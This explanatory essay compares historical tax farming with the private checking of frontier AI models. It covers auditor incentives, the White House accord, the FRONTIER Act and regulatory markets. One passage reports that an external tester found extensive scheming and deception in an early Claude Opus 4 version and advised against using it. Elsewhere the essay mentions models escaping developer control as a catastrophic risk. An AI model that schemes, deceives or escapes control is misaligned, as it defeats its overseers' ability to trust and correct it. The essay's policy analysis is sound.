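# What Historical Tax Farming Teaches About Privatized AI Safety Assurance

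## What was tax farming, and why compare it with paying firms to check AI?

Under tax farming, a state sells or leases a private contractor the right to collect a tax. The contractor, called a tax farmer, owes the treasury an agreed sum (the lease price) and keeps the rest of what taxpayers pay. "Farm" in this sense probably comes from the medieval Latin *firma*, a fixed agreement, and does not refer to agriculture. Almost all premodern states and empires used private tax collectors, according to *The Perils of Privatization* (2007), a study of the Roman case. Most states have since moved to direct collection by their own salaried officials.

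*Tax Collection in History* (Coşgel and Miceli, 2007) dates the first Roman auctions of tax leases to the third century BC. Roman tax farmers still held contracts after Augustus became emperor in 27 BC. The Ottoman Empire relied heavily on auctioned leases in the early modern period, especially from the late sixteenth century. French kings leased taxes from the Middle Ages until the Revolution, after 1681 through a single company (Johnson and Koyama, 2013, *Tax farming and the origins of state capacity in England and France*). The English crown opened its customs to competitive leasing in 1568, and ended customs farming in 1671 and excise farming in 1683. The Dutch Republic farmed many of its taxes until 1748.

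Governments now face a somewhat similar decision about artificial intelligence. A handful of companies, often called frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and somebody has to check whether the models and the companies' safety precautions are as good as the companies say. Private firms and non-profits already do some of this checking, usually for a fee from the company they check. How much public weight their findings should carry is still unsettled.

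### Three ways to pay a collector

Economists describe a ruler and a tax collector as principal and agent. The principal delegates a task to the agent, who usually knows more about the work than the principal can find out. A king in Paris cannot see whether his collector at the Bordeaux customs post searched a ship or took a bribe from its captain. He can pay other people to watch the collector, or choose a form of payment that makes the collector want to search ships even when nobody is watching.

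Coşgel and Miceli sort the contracts that rulers used to collect taxes by what the payment depends on. Under a fixed rent, which is tax farming proper, the farmer owes the same lease price whatever he takes in. He is the residual claimant, meaning he keeps whatever is left after the fixed payments and bears the loss if receipts fall short. The state doesn't need to count his receipts or watch him work, but it does need some idea beforehand of what the tax could yield (the tax base), or it will sell the lease for too little. In an auction, the bidders estimate this themselves. A state that bargains with a single contractor has to make its own survey or rely on prices from earlier auctions.

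A share contract divides the actual receipts at a ratio fixed in advance. Both sides receive more in good years and less in bad ones, and each gets part of any extra revenue. The state has to measure receipts, and a collector who can hide some of them, or bribe the clerk who counts them, ends up with more than his share. Coşgel and Miceli think this is why share contracts were rare. The best-known exception is the excise in Prussian cities from the 1680s, where in their view the state could count receipts at little expense.

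Under direct collection, an official earns a salary and turns in everything he collects. The state bears the risk and keeps any extra revenue, while the official gains nothing by collecting more. The state therefore has to monitor his effort, and in practice it hired supervisors to do so.

Whether a tax collector is a private person doesn't determine how he is paid. Prussia gave its share contracts to state officials. The Ottomans hired private collectors on wages for one seventeenth-century levy, and soldiers and palace servants bid at Ottoman lease auctions. The term "tax farmer" is more useful when limited to collectors who pay a fixed price and keep the residual, because the incentive comes from the residual. Some historians use it for every private collector.

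### A tax worth 100

Suppose a tax can lawfully yield 100 a year and costs 10 to collect, and the state leases the right to collect it for 80. In an ordinary year the tax farmer collects 100, spends 10, pays the state 80 and keeps 10. The table compares this with a share contract, under which the collector keeps 20 percent and covers his own costs, and with a salaried service that costs the state 10 to run. The figures for officials show what they gain on top of their pay.

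| Receipts | Lease for 80 | 20 percent share | Salaried officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year: 100 | State 80, farmer 10 | State 80, collector 10 | State 90, officials 0 |
| Good year: 110 | State 80, farmer 20 | State 88, collector 12 | State 100, officials 0 |
| Bad year: 90 | State 80, farmer 0 | State 72, collector 8 | State 80, officials 0 |
| Ordinary year plus 10 taken illegally: 110 | State 80, farmer 20 | State 88, collector 12 | State 100, officials 0 |

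A rise of a tenth in receipts doubles the farmer's profit and a fall of a tenth wipes it out, but the state gets its 80 either way. If receipts fall to 80, however, the farmer loses 10, and a farmer who cannot absorb that loss will default on the payment to the state.

The last row has the same figures as the good year, except that taxpayers have lost 10 they did not owe. The farmer keeps all 10. A collector on a share keeps 2 if he declares the money and 10 if he can conceal it, and a salaried official has to steal the money to profit from it. The treasury that leased the tax receives 80 in every row, so nobody could tell from its accounts whether the farmer had been unlucky, lucky or extortionate.

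Coşgel and Miceli model the collector's receipts as R = f(e)B, where B is the tax base, e is the collector's effort in money terms, and f rises with effort at a decreasing rate. A tax farmer who knows the base keeps working until one more coin's worth of effort brings in exactly one coin, or f′(e)B = 1. A collector on a 20 percent share stops when it brings in five, since he keeps only one of them. (If the collector does not mind risk, the best share is 100 percent in return for a fixed fee, which makes him a residual claimant like the tax farmer.) With salaried staff, the state sets the effort, but each unit also costs an amount s to supervise, so the state does best to stop when the last unit brings in 1 + s.

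In this model, the tax farmer puts in the efficient amount of effort and adjusts it each year to the state of the tax base. That adjustment is worth more when a tax fluctuates more. The authors use this to explain why rulers were more willing to lease customs, which were exposed to wars and exchange rates, than excises on regional trade. However, the government in the model cares only about net revenue, and the equations leave out the harm to taxpayers who pay more than the law requires.

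### Why rulers leased their taxes

The usual explanation for tax farming is that a lease gave the ruler a fixed income. In the Roman provinces, companies of contractors bid a binding sum for a period of years, then kept any surplus or bore any shortfall. Gutiérrez and Martínez‑Esteller (2021), in *Tax collection in the Roman Empire*, say an important advantage was that Rome knew its revenue and received it in advance. Coşgel and Miceli doubt that a wish to avoid risk explains much. A government that draws on many taxes and regions can absorb a bad harvest in one of them better than a single contractor can, and a lease adds the risk that the contractor goes bankrupt. Johnson and Koyama point out that English and French tax farmers could get their rent reduced after a war or some other shock, so the king rarely received a fixed amount.

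Rulers also wanted cash early, and a farmer who paid in advance was in effect lending the state its own future taxes. Coşgel and Miceli question this explanation because the farmer had to borrow the money too, quite possibly from lenders the state could have approached directly. Johnson and Koyama offer at least a partial answer. A king could not credibly promise to repay anyone. If one farmer among many lent to him, he could keep the loan, cancel the lease and sell it to a rival. A small group of financiers holding all the leases could punish him together, so they could safely lend more. This explains leases to a cartel, but not the open auctions that came earlier.

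Leasing also let rulers collect taxes without a bureaucracy of their own. Republican Rome had no census or land register for its provinces, and Gutiérrez and Martínez‑Esteller argue that building a fiscal administration would have required a large outlay with an uncertain return. Local knowledge mattered in France, where a noble from Bordeaux could manage the tax on the region's wine trade better than one from Auvergne. Tax farmers also had less reason than local officials to collude with smugglers, because they themselves lost money when duty went unpaid. Johnson and Koyama report that historians agree Elizabeth I got more from her customs leases than she ever had from direct collection.

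Finally, an auction could reveal what a tax was worth. Suppose three bidders could collect the tax in the example for 10, 12 and 15, so the lease is worth 90, 88 and 85 to them. In an open ascending auction, the price rises to about 88, where the second bidder drops out and the bidder with the lowest collection costs wins. The state learns something about the cost of collection without measuring it. With more bidders, the price moves closer to 90.

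Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* helps explain why the lease might sell for only 80. Smith accepted that the farmer's profit had to cover his advance, risk, trouble and skill. But he argued that few people had the capital or credit to bid, that even fewer also had the knowledge, and that those few would "find it more for their interest to combine together" and offer much less than the tax was worth. He concluded that a government should set up its own administration and save the profit. In the example, this is good advice only if the state's officials can do the job for less than 20. The state nets 90 if they cost 10, but if they cost 25 it nets 75, which is less than the 80 it would get from the lease.

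### Audits, red teams and certificates

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic examination of an organization's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party, which then gives assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organization meets a standard. It argues that auditors of AI companies should see much that the public cannot, including training processes, governance records and the inner workings of models.

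Red-teaming means attacking or misusing a system, with permission, to find its faults. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes a 2023 US executive order that calls it "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Certification is a formal statement that a product or company meets a specified standard, so others can rely on the result without repeating the tests.

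A company might claim that its model will not help with cyberattacks. A red team tries to get such help from the model. An auditor checks how the company responded to the red team's successes and whether the model on sale is the one the team tested. A certifier then issues a certificate that a hospital or an insurer can act on. The certificate may not stay accurate for long. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks.

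Their case for private auditors begins with the difficulty outsiders face, since many of the relevant details are confidential and take an expert to interpret. Companies in other industries have a poor record of checking their own work, and the authors do not want to depend entirely on governments to have the necessary expertise, capacity and agility. Republican Rome was also short of administrative capacity and had no census of its provinces.

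*Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes an arrangement closer in form to tax farming. Governments would require AI companies to buy regulatory services from competing private regulators, and would authorize those regulators to impose requirements and collect fines. The regulators would then hold some public power, as tax farmers did, and the government would regulate the market in which they compete.

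However, a tax farmer paid the state and collected money from the public, whereas an AI auditor typically charges the company it examines and owes the state nothing. Gutiérrez and Martínez‑Esteller say their Roman history is useful to current debates about which public activities to contract out, but they are writing about taxes, and any application to AI is an inference.

The comparison is worth trying because in both cases the state relies on a private party for a public power or judgment that it cannot easily exercise or check itself. A treasury that receives a fixed 80 every year does not know how the tax farmer treated the taxpayers, and a regulator that receives a clean report every year may not know whether the company was safe or the auditor was lenient. The question is how much of what went wrong with tax farming came from that ignorance, which AI assurance may share, and how much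 came from the farmer's right to keep whatever he collected beyond his payment to the state, which an auditor on a fixed fee does not have.

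## Who checks frontier AI models now, and who pays them?

No federal law in the United States requires an AI company to let outsiders check its models. Instead, there is a voluntary agreement, a bill in Congress, some state and European measures, and a few organizations that test models when developers give them access. These arrangements differ in who picks the checker, who pays, who reads the report, and what happens after an unfavorable report.

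### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). The accord has four layers, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company should run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them again. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

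The accord creates no legal duty. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

It also had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for its technical safety controls by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditor to finish.

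A company can therefore meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor up to a month before there are definite standards to audit against. The auditor's job is also somewhat vague. The accord describes an assessment of whether the controls work, while the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, describes companies hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety". An auditor could confirm that a company runs all its tests on schedule without forming an opinion on whether the model is safe.

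Each company chooses and hires its own auditor. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the terms that Mascellino and Stan describe don't require anyone to publish the report or send it to the government. If the findings are bad, the committee is supposed to make sure the company deals with them, but nobody outside the company can force it to.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then review them favorably. It could also agree to a scope that leaves out major risks, and customers might mistake its report for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, explain their methods and accept independent reviews of their work. Her firm,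 Schellman, sells accredited assurance and would probably gain from stricter entry requirements. Still, the definitions she says are missing do not appear in Mascellino's summary of the accord either.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (House of Representatives, 2026), a bill in Congress, would make outside checks compulsory. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone measure drawn from the broader Great American AI Act. The bill would apply to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large companies in this group would have to hire an auditor every year. Very large ones would also need an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body the government licenses to assess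 AI developers.

| | Yearly auditor | IVO |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| AI spending over three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Main question | Has the company followed its own safety framework? | Are the framework and precautions good enough? |
| Government license | Not needed | Needed |
| Reports | Once a year | At least every six months |
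| Who receives the report | The company | The company and the government, at the same time |
| Rule on fees | Payment may not depend on results | None in the bill |

A company needs the IVO only if it reaches both the revenue figure and the spending figure. A company that spent $30 billion on AI in three years but had only $4 billion in revenue would need the auditor but not the IVO.

The yearly auditor works from a document that the company writes. Every large developer would have to publish and follow a framework that explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for these frameworks. A company could significantly change its framework as long as it published a justification within 30 days. If an auditor found that a company had broken a commitment, the company might therefore remove that commitment before the next year's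 audit.

The company picks the auditor and may pay for the work, but neither may have a financial interest in the other. The bill does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would count. The auditor must list any other conflicts of interest among the people who worked on the audit, but the bill does not explicitly require it to remove those people from the audit. The bill also doesn't limit how long an auditor can serve the same company, or stop a company from replacing an auditor after a critical report.

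Within 30 days of receiving the audit, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The Commerce Department gets an unredacted copy. A developer that fails to follow its framework breaks the law and risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. But the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general would have to bring the case, and the auditor has no duty to alert them.

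### What an IVO would do

An IVO has the harder job of judging whether a developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property, if the model contributes in certain ways, such as by helping someone build a weapon or escaping its developer's control.

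On a simple reading, this is a calculation of expected costs and benefits. Suppose a model offers $5 billion in benefits and could cause an accident costing $1 trillion. If the chance of the accident is one in a thousand, the expected loss is $1 billion and the model passes. If the chance is one in a hundred, the expected loss is $10 billion and it fails. Two competent IVOs could easily differ tenfold in their estimates, since nobody has good data on accidents of this kind. A government official would find it difficult to tell which had been too lenient.

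The IVO sends its report to the company and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, so the company can't withhold a finished report, though it might still see a draft because the bill doesn't forbid it. The report must mention any serious limits on what the IVO could examine. The company has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will respond to the recommendations, and the IVO has another seven to give a signed opinion on whether the response is adequate. Within 30 days of getting the report, the company must send that opinion and a summary of the main findings to the Under Secretary, and publish a redacted version. If the IVO later learns that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to report this.

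The bill sets penalties for companies that refuse access, fail to file reports or mislead the government, but does not itself require them to carry out the recommendations. It leaves the Commerce Department to decide by regulation when corrective action becomes mandatory.

The response to emergencies is much stronger. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model for up to 45 days, and afterwards for renewable periods of 90 days. Violating such an order could cost $10 million a day. But if an IVO considers a model's safeguards inadequate and sees no imminent danger, the company could publish the report, disagree with it and keep selling the model, unless the regulations provide for this case.

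### Licenses, lawsuits and dismissal

To get a license, an IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan covering its methods, its staff's qualifications and any subcontractors. The regulations must require IVOs to report their funding sources and to check their own staff and leaders for ties to the industry.

The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if its plan is misleading, if it departs from the plan in an important way, if it loses its independence, if its methods become obsolete, or if it breaches its other duties under the bill. The bill more or less penalizes leniency too, because an IVO loses its license when models it has verified fall short of acceptable mitigation, unless it reported the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer then failed to make. This exception gives an IVO a good reason to write down what it finds.

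But someone has to discover the shortfall first. The Under Secretary may order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings. That could serve as a back-check (a repeat inspection by someone independent), but the bill doesn't require a different IVO to do it.

Losing the license matters more because victims could rarely sue. An IVO that held a license at the time of its assessment would be immune from claims over losses from a catastrophic risk. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which the plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence. A business that lost $2 billion because an IVO deliberately ignored a flaw would have no claim against the IVO. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly making misrepresentations in their reports but sets no fine for doing so.

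The section on IVOs doesn't specify who pays them. A very large developer must "retain" one, which suggests the developer pays. The ban on fees that depend on results appears only in the section on yearly auditors, although the Commerce Department could presumably add one for IVOs. There is also no minimum contract length or rule on when a developer may dismiss its IVO. An IVO with three equal clients would lose a third of its income if one left for a more accommodating competitor.

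The Commerce Department would have to decide how an organization that earns all its money from AI companies can show that it is independent of them. The bill's sponsors seem to have expected independence to be a problem. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand and what threatens their independence.

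The bill's sponsors are three Republicans and three Democrats. The last action in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) record is the bill's referral to two House committees on the day Obernolte introduced it. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and a member of the next Congress would have to reintroduce it.

### Which models would count

The 10²⁶ threshold may already be too high. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of those models advanced the frontier. The bill counts the original training run, fine-tuning, and other later training. If Kaplan counted the same way, most of Anthropic's 2026 models would not be "frontier models" under the bill.

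The bill might still apply to Anthropic, because a company becomes a frontier developer by training, or starting to train, a single model above the computing-power threshold. But Anthropic's safety framework would only have to cover models above that threshold, and the yearly auditor checks compliance with the framework, so a capable model trained with less computing power could go unexamined.

The Commerce Department couldn't solve this by regulation. The bill requires the department to consider better algorithms and hardware when it reviews the threshold, but only allows it to raise the number. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, since they let a company train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in model capabilities.

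### State, European and company versions

The House bill would also prevent states from placing new obligations on AI developers in three areas, including third-party auditing. State measures in this area include Connecticut's pilot program for IVOs and Illinois's SB 315. Whether the bill would override a state program depends on whether that program is mandatory for developers. A state could probably still run a voluntary one.

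California's SB 813, which failed, would have made certification voluntary. Under its sponsor's first draft in 2025, a developer could seek certification from a private body approved by the state. If someone later sued the developer over an injury or property damage, the developer could use the certificate as part of its defense.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent external evaluators test their most capable models. They may skip this if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they looked for a qualified evaluator and did not find one. The company picks the evaluator, as it does under the White House accord. But it must also report on its safety assessment to the European Commission's AI Office, and the Commission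 can fine companies that violate the Act.

Anthropic has circulated its own bill in the US Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the draft would not require evaluators to have a license. The government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The government also could not revoke a careless evaluator's license, which is the main penalty for carelessness under the FRONTIER Act.

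### The case for private checkers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, make the best-known argument for licensing private regulators in their regulatory markets proposal. They argue that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves are not accountable to the public. Under their plan, the government would set the required outcomes, and licensed private regulators would compete to find cheaper or less burdensome ways to reach them. The government would then have to supervise a few regulators instead of following every company's technical work.

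This seems convincing where the government can measure the outcome. If the target is a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, officials can count accidents and withdraw the license of a regulator whose clients have too many. It's much less clear how they would do this for catastrophes that have not happened. A treasury that leased out a tax knew when the tax farmer had failed to pay, but a government would get no such warning about a lenient AI regulator, whose leniency might attract clients. Hadfield and Clark rely on government oversight to prevent this, so the government would still need much of the expertise that the plan was meant to spare it.

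Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, proposed a different bargain in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Private bodies authorized and overseen by the government would certify developers that opted in. In return, those developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. Fathom, a non-profit, has promoted independent verification organizations (IVOs) to state legislatures and supported California's SB 813, which offered developers a similar exchange.

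Ball's plan gives companies a reason to volunteer, which matters when a legislature is unwilling to compel them. It also makes a certificate valuable regardless of how carefully the certifier worked, so a company would gain from finding a lenient certifier. The FRONTIER Act gives the legal protection to the IVO instead. The developer can still be sued, so it has some reason to want an accurate assessment, but the IVO has less to lose from a bad one. Neither plan leaves both the developer and the certifier fully liable for a mistake. A practical argument for protecting the IVO is that a small organization could not pay for a billion-dollar accident and might refuse to do the work without protection.

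### What outside testers get today

Most outside testing of frontier models still depends on what the developer agrees to. METR, a Californian non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, has refused payment from AI companies for its evaluations. But it has used free model access and computing credits from them, and it still depends on the developer's permission. METR had about four weeks of access to OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's evaluation report before it was published.

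An unfavorable finding can make a difference even when nobody has to act on it. In 2025 Anthropic let Apollo Research, a British organization that tests models for deceptive behavior, examine an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo found so much scheming and deception that it advised against using that version, even inside the company. Anthropic released a later version and included Apollo's advice in the public report accompanying it. That speaks well of Anthropic in this case, but Anthropic itself decided whether to give Apollo access, how to respond to the warning and whether to publish it.

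Commercial assurance is developing alongside this work. Desai describes a joint offering from the main professional body for American accountants and AIUC, a company with its own standard for AI agents. It combines a conventional examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. Desai argues that AI assurance needs both accountants, who know how to examine controls and evidence, and technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them.

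Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to help readers of these reports tell a quick look from a thorough investigation. AAL-1, the lowest, is an audit of particular systems over a limited period. At AAL-4, the auditor continuously verifies the company's claims, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

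The White House accord does not specify a level. A company can meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor to interview managers for a week or by giving an auditor a year of access to its models, records and staff.

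## Does the way a checker is paid push toward harshness or leniency?

A tax farmer earned more by collecting more, so he had a reason to be harsh, and the best-known complaint against tax farmers was that they took more from people than the law allowed. An auditor paid a fixed fee by an AI company earns nothing extra by finding more faults and could lose the client by writing a harsh report, so its pay favors leniency. The comparison between tax farming and AI assurance is weakest on this point.

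### Two chains of payment

The White House accord and the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit both allow the company being examined to choose and pay its checker. The table compares this auditee-pays arrangement with a tax lease.

| | Tax farmer | AI auditor under auditee-pays |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the contractor? | The state | The company under examination |
| Where does the money come from? | Taxpayers | The company |
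| What does the state receive? | The lease price | At most, a copy of the report |
| How can the contractor earn more? | Collect more, or spend less on collecting | Keep the client, or do less work for the same fee |
| Who can replace the contractor? | The state | The company |
| Who loses from the most tempting abuse? | Taxpayers, who usually notice | The public, which usually doesn't |

A harsh tax farmer gains at the expense of the merchant he taxes, whereas a lenient auditor and the company it audits both gain at the expense of people the model might harm. A merchant who pays 12 on a duty of 10 knows he has lost 2 and has every reason to complain. When an auditor tones down a warning, the people at risk know nothing about it. A government that waited for complaints would therefore hear about harsh tax farmers much sooner than about lenient auditors.

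Collusion, a secret or tacit bargain at the expense of whoever delegated the work, is a risk in both tax farming and AI auditing, and may be easier in auditing. Adam Smith worried about tax farmers colluding with rival bidders, but farmers had less reason to make deals with smugglers, who cost them money. An auditor loses no money when a company hides a fault, so it has no comparable reason to refuse a deal with the company it inspects.

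Capture, in which an overseer or lawmaker ends up serving the interest it should be checking, can happen whether the contractor is harsh or lenient. French kings depended on the financiers who held their tax leases. A government that learned about AI only from a few developers and their auditors could similarly come to depend on their knowledge. It would also lose practice in testing models itself. An official who has never tested a model can't easily tell whether an audit was thorough, just as one who has never collected customs can't tell whether a lease is priced too low.

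### Paying enforcers by results

The economic theory of paid enforcement starts from the problem of bribes. *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) considers a salaried official who catches someone facing a $1,000 fine. The official gains nothing from a conviction, so both are better off if the offender pays the official $200 to forget the matter.

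One of their remedies was to pay officials more than they could earn elsewhere and dismiss those who took bribes. Suppose an official earns $30,000 a year more than he would in his next best job and has ten years left to work. Dismissal would cost him $300,000. If he has a 20 percent chance of getting caught, taking a bribe costs him $60,000 on average, so he should refuse any bribe smaller than that. The state can recover the cost of the high wages by charging officials a fee when they start the job.

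Their more radical remedy was to let private enforcers investigate and prosecute offenses and keep the fines, but pay the defendant's legal costs when they lost. Since a conviction is now worth $1,000 to the enforcer, he has no reason to accept a smaller bribe. A tax farmer had much the same incentive. Garoupa and Klerman (2010), in *Corruption and Private Law Enforcement*, add that the government could auction the right to enforce the law and collect the rewards, which would amount to farming out the fines.

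Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, replied that letting private enforcers keep the fines would produce too much enforcement. Suppose an offense does $100 of harm. Catching every offender is expensive, so the state catches one in ten and fines him $1,000. The average offender still expects to pay $100, and the state saves on policing. But a private enforcer would be willing to spend up to $1,000 on one more conviction for an offense that did only $100 of harm, so the high fine meant to reduce spending on enforcement would increase it.

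Landes and Posner compared private enforcement with the best possible public enforcement and acknowledged that actual public agencies might do worse. Paying officials salaries doesn't necessarily remove their agency's profit motive. *For-Profit Public Enforcement* (Lemos and Minzner, 2014) examines the financial incentives of public enforcers, who impose billions of dollars in penalties every year.

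The state could limit private enforcement by paying a reward smaller than the fine, but this brings back bribery. If the fine is $1,000 and the reward is $300, the offender and the enforcer both gain from any bribe between those amounts. Garoupa and Klerman point out that if the reward is larger than the fine, enforcers can profit by paying people to commit crimes and then turning them in. Only a reward equal to the fine removes both temptations, but it leads to the excessive enforcement that Landes and Posner described.

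This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to pay AI auditors by results. Suppose a bad finding would delay a model and cost its developer $500 million. If the auditor's bounty were $5 million, the developer could offer far more than that to keep the finding quiet and still come out ahead. Raising the bounty to $500 million would remove the room for such a deal, but it would also make it worthwhile to spend hundreds of millions of dollars looking for one more fault.

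Results-based pay also rewards false findings. Landes and Posner note that an enforcer can increase his catch by inventing an offense, accusing an innocent person, encouraging a crime, or waiting for an attempted crime to be completed. They saw no good reason to expect more of this from private enforcers than from public ones, partly because proving a false charge usually costs more than proving a true one. Their argument is weaker for AI testing, where the tester designs the situation and often has to judge what counts as a failure. A red team on a bounty could contrive a scenario in which a model looks dangerous, or keep quiet about a real flaw until the bounty goes up.

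The number of enforcers also affects how strictly they enforce. In Garoupa and Klerman's model, if only one enforcer knows about each offense, a monopoly enforcer puts in half as much effort as competing enforcers would at the same reward. The monopolist holds back because each conviction deters future offenders, whose convictions would have brought it income. If several enforcers know about the same offense, bribing one is futile because another can still prosecute. For AI, this suggests giving a second evaluator access to the same model and records. Hiring more auditors would help much less if each saw a different company.

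### Quality that a contract cannot specify

An auditor on a flat fee avoids the problems of a bounty but can still profit by doing worse work. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, asked when a government should hire a private contractor instead of using its own employees. Their main example was prisons. A contract can specify the number of beds, but it's hard to write down everything that makes a guard careful and humane. The contractor can cut costs in ways the contract doesn't forbid and keep all the savings. A public employee needs the government's approval to make such cuts and receives only part of the gain, so he has less reason to look for them.

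In the model, private ownership also encourages useful innovation. A contractor who finds a way to improve quality can negotiate a higher price, while an employee would again receive a smaller share of the benefit. The model implies that public provision is better when cost-cutting would seriously damage quality, when innovation matters little, and when corruption in awarding contracts is severe.

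AI auditing meets the condition about damage to quality. Suppose an auditor with a $4 million contract can save $1 million by replacing six weeks of expert probing with standard automated tests. The report may list the same number of tests, and the client may be happier with it. But innovation also matters a great deal, because testers need new methods for every generation of models. The theory therefore gives a reason to worry about private auditors, but it doesn't show that government employees would do better.

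Tax leases had a similar gap, because they set a price but could not fully specify how the farmer should treat taxpayers. The farmer profited from this gap by being too harsh, while an auditor would probably profit from the gap in its contract by being too lenient.

### When would an auditor soften a finding?

In Becker and Stigler's model, a well-paid official stays honest because the state can take away a valuable job. When the audited company pays the auditor, the company holds that power instead, so the prospect of future income gives the auditor a reason to be lenient.

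Suppose an auditor who cares only about money finds a serious fault. Reporting it plainly raises the chance of losing the client by *q*, and the client's future business is worth *V*. Softening the finding carries a chance *e* that somebody will expose it, and exposure would bring a penalty *P*. The auditor softens the finding when

*q* × *V* > *e* × *P*.

Suppose the auditor makes a profit of $1 million a year from the client and, unless dismissed, expects to keep the client for five more years. Ignoring interest, *V* is $5 million. A plain report raises the chance of dismissal by 40 percentage points, so it costs the auditor $2 million on average. If the chance of exposure is 5 percent and the penalty is $20 million, softening the report costs only $1 million on average. The table changes one part of the example at a time, except in the last row.

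| Change | Average cost of honesty | Average cost of softening | Auditor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 million | $1 million | Soften |
| Limits on dismissal cut *q* to 10 percent | $0.5 million | $1 million | Report |
| The auditor must leave after one more year | $0.4 million | $1 million | Report |
| Consulting work adds $3 million to *V* | $3.2 million | $1 million | Soften |
| Back-checks raise *e* to 20 percent | $2 million | $4 million | Report |
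| The penalty rises to $50 million | $2 million | $2.5 million | Report |
| The penalty rises to $50 million, but the auditor can lose only $15 million | $2 million | $0.75 million | Soften |

A multi-year contract that the company can't easily end would lower *q*, and letting someone else choose the auditor could reduce it almost to zero. Compulsory rotation and a ban on consulting would lower *V*. But an auditor who rotates out after a year may have only just learned how the company works.

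Back-checks and whistleblower protection raise *e*. If an independent team repeated one audit in five and caught a softened finding four times out of five, *e* would rise from 5 to about 20 percent. Clear standards would also help, since without them it's hard to prove that an auditor softened anything.

Fines, lawsuits and the loss of a license all raise *P*, but an auditor can't lose more than it has. In the last row, a firm worth $15 million would prefer to report the fault only if the chance of exposure exceeded 13 percent. Governments that rely on small specialist auditors may therefore gain more from additional back-checks than from larger fines.

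The example leaves out other clients. Only six companies signed the White House accord, and if two other clients would also leave a strict auditor, honesty could cost the auditor $6 million instead of $2 million. But some companies may want a strict auditor because their customers would trust its reports, so honesty could also bring in business. Real auditors also have professional pride, and they may convince themselves that a favorable reading is right without calculating what they would gain from it.

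### Why bounties fail when companies adapt

So far, this section has treated the AI company mainly as the party that hires and fires the checker. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models what happens when companies adjust their behavior to the checker's quality. In the model, the government pays private regulators, called auditors in the 2024 journal version, but cannot tell good ones from bad ones.

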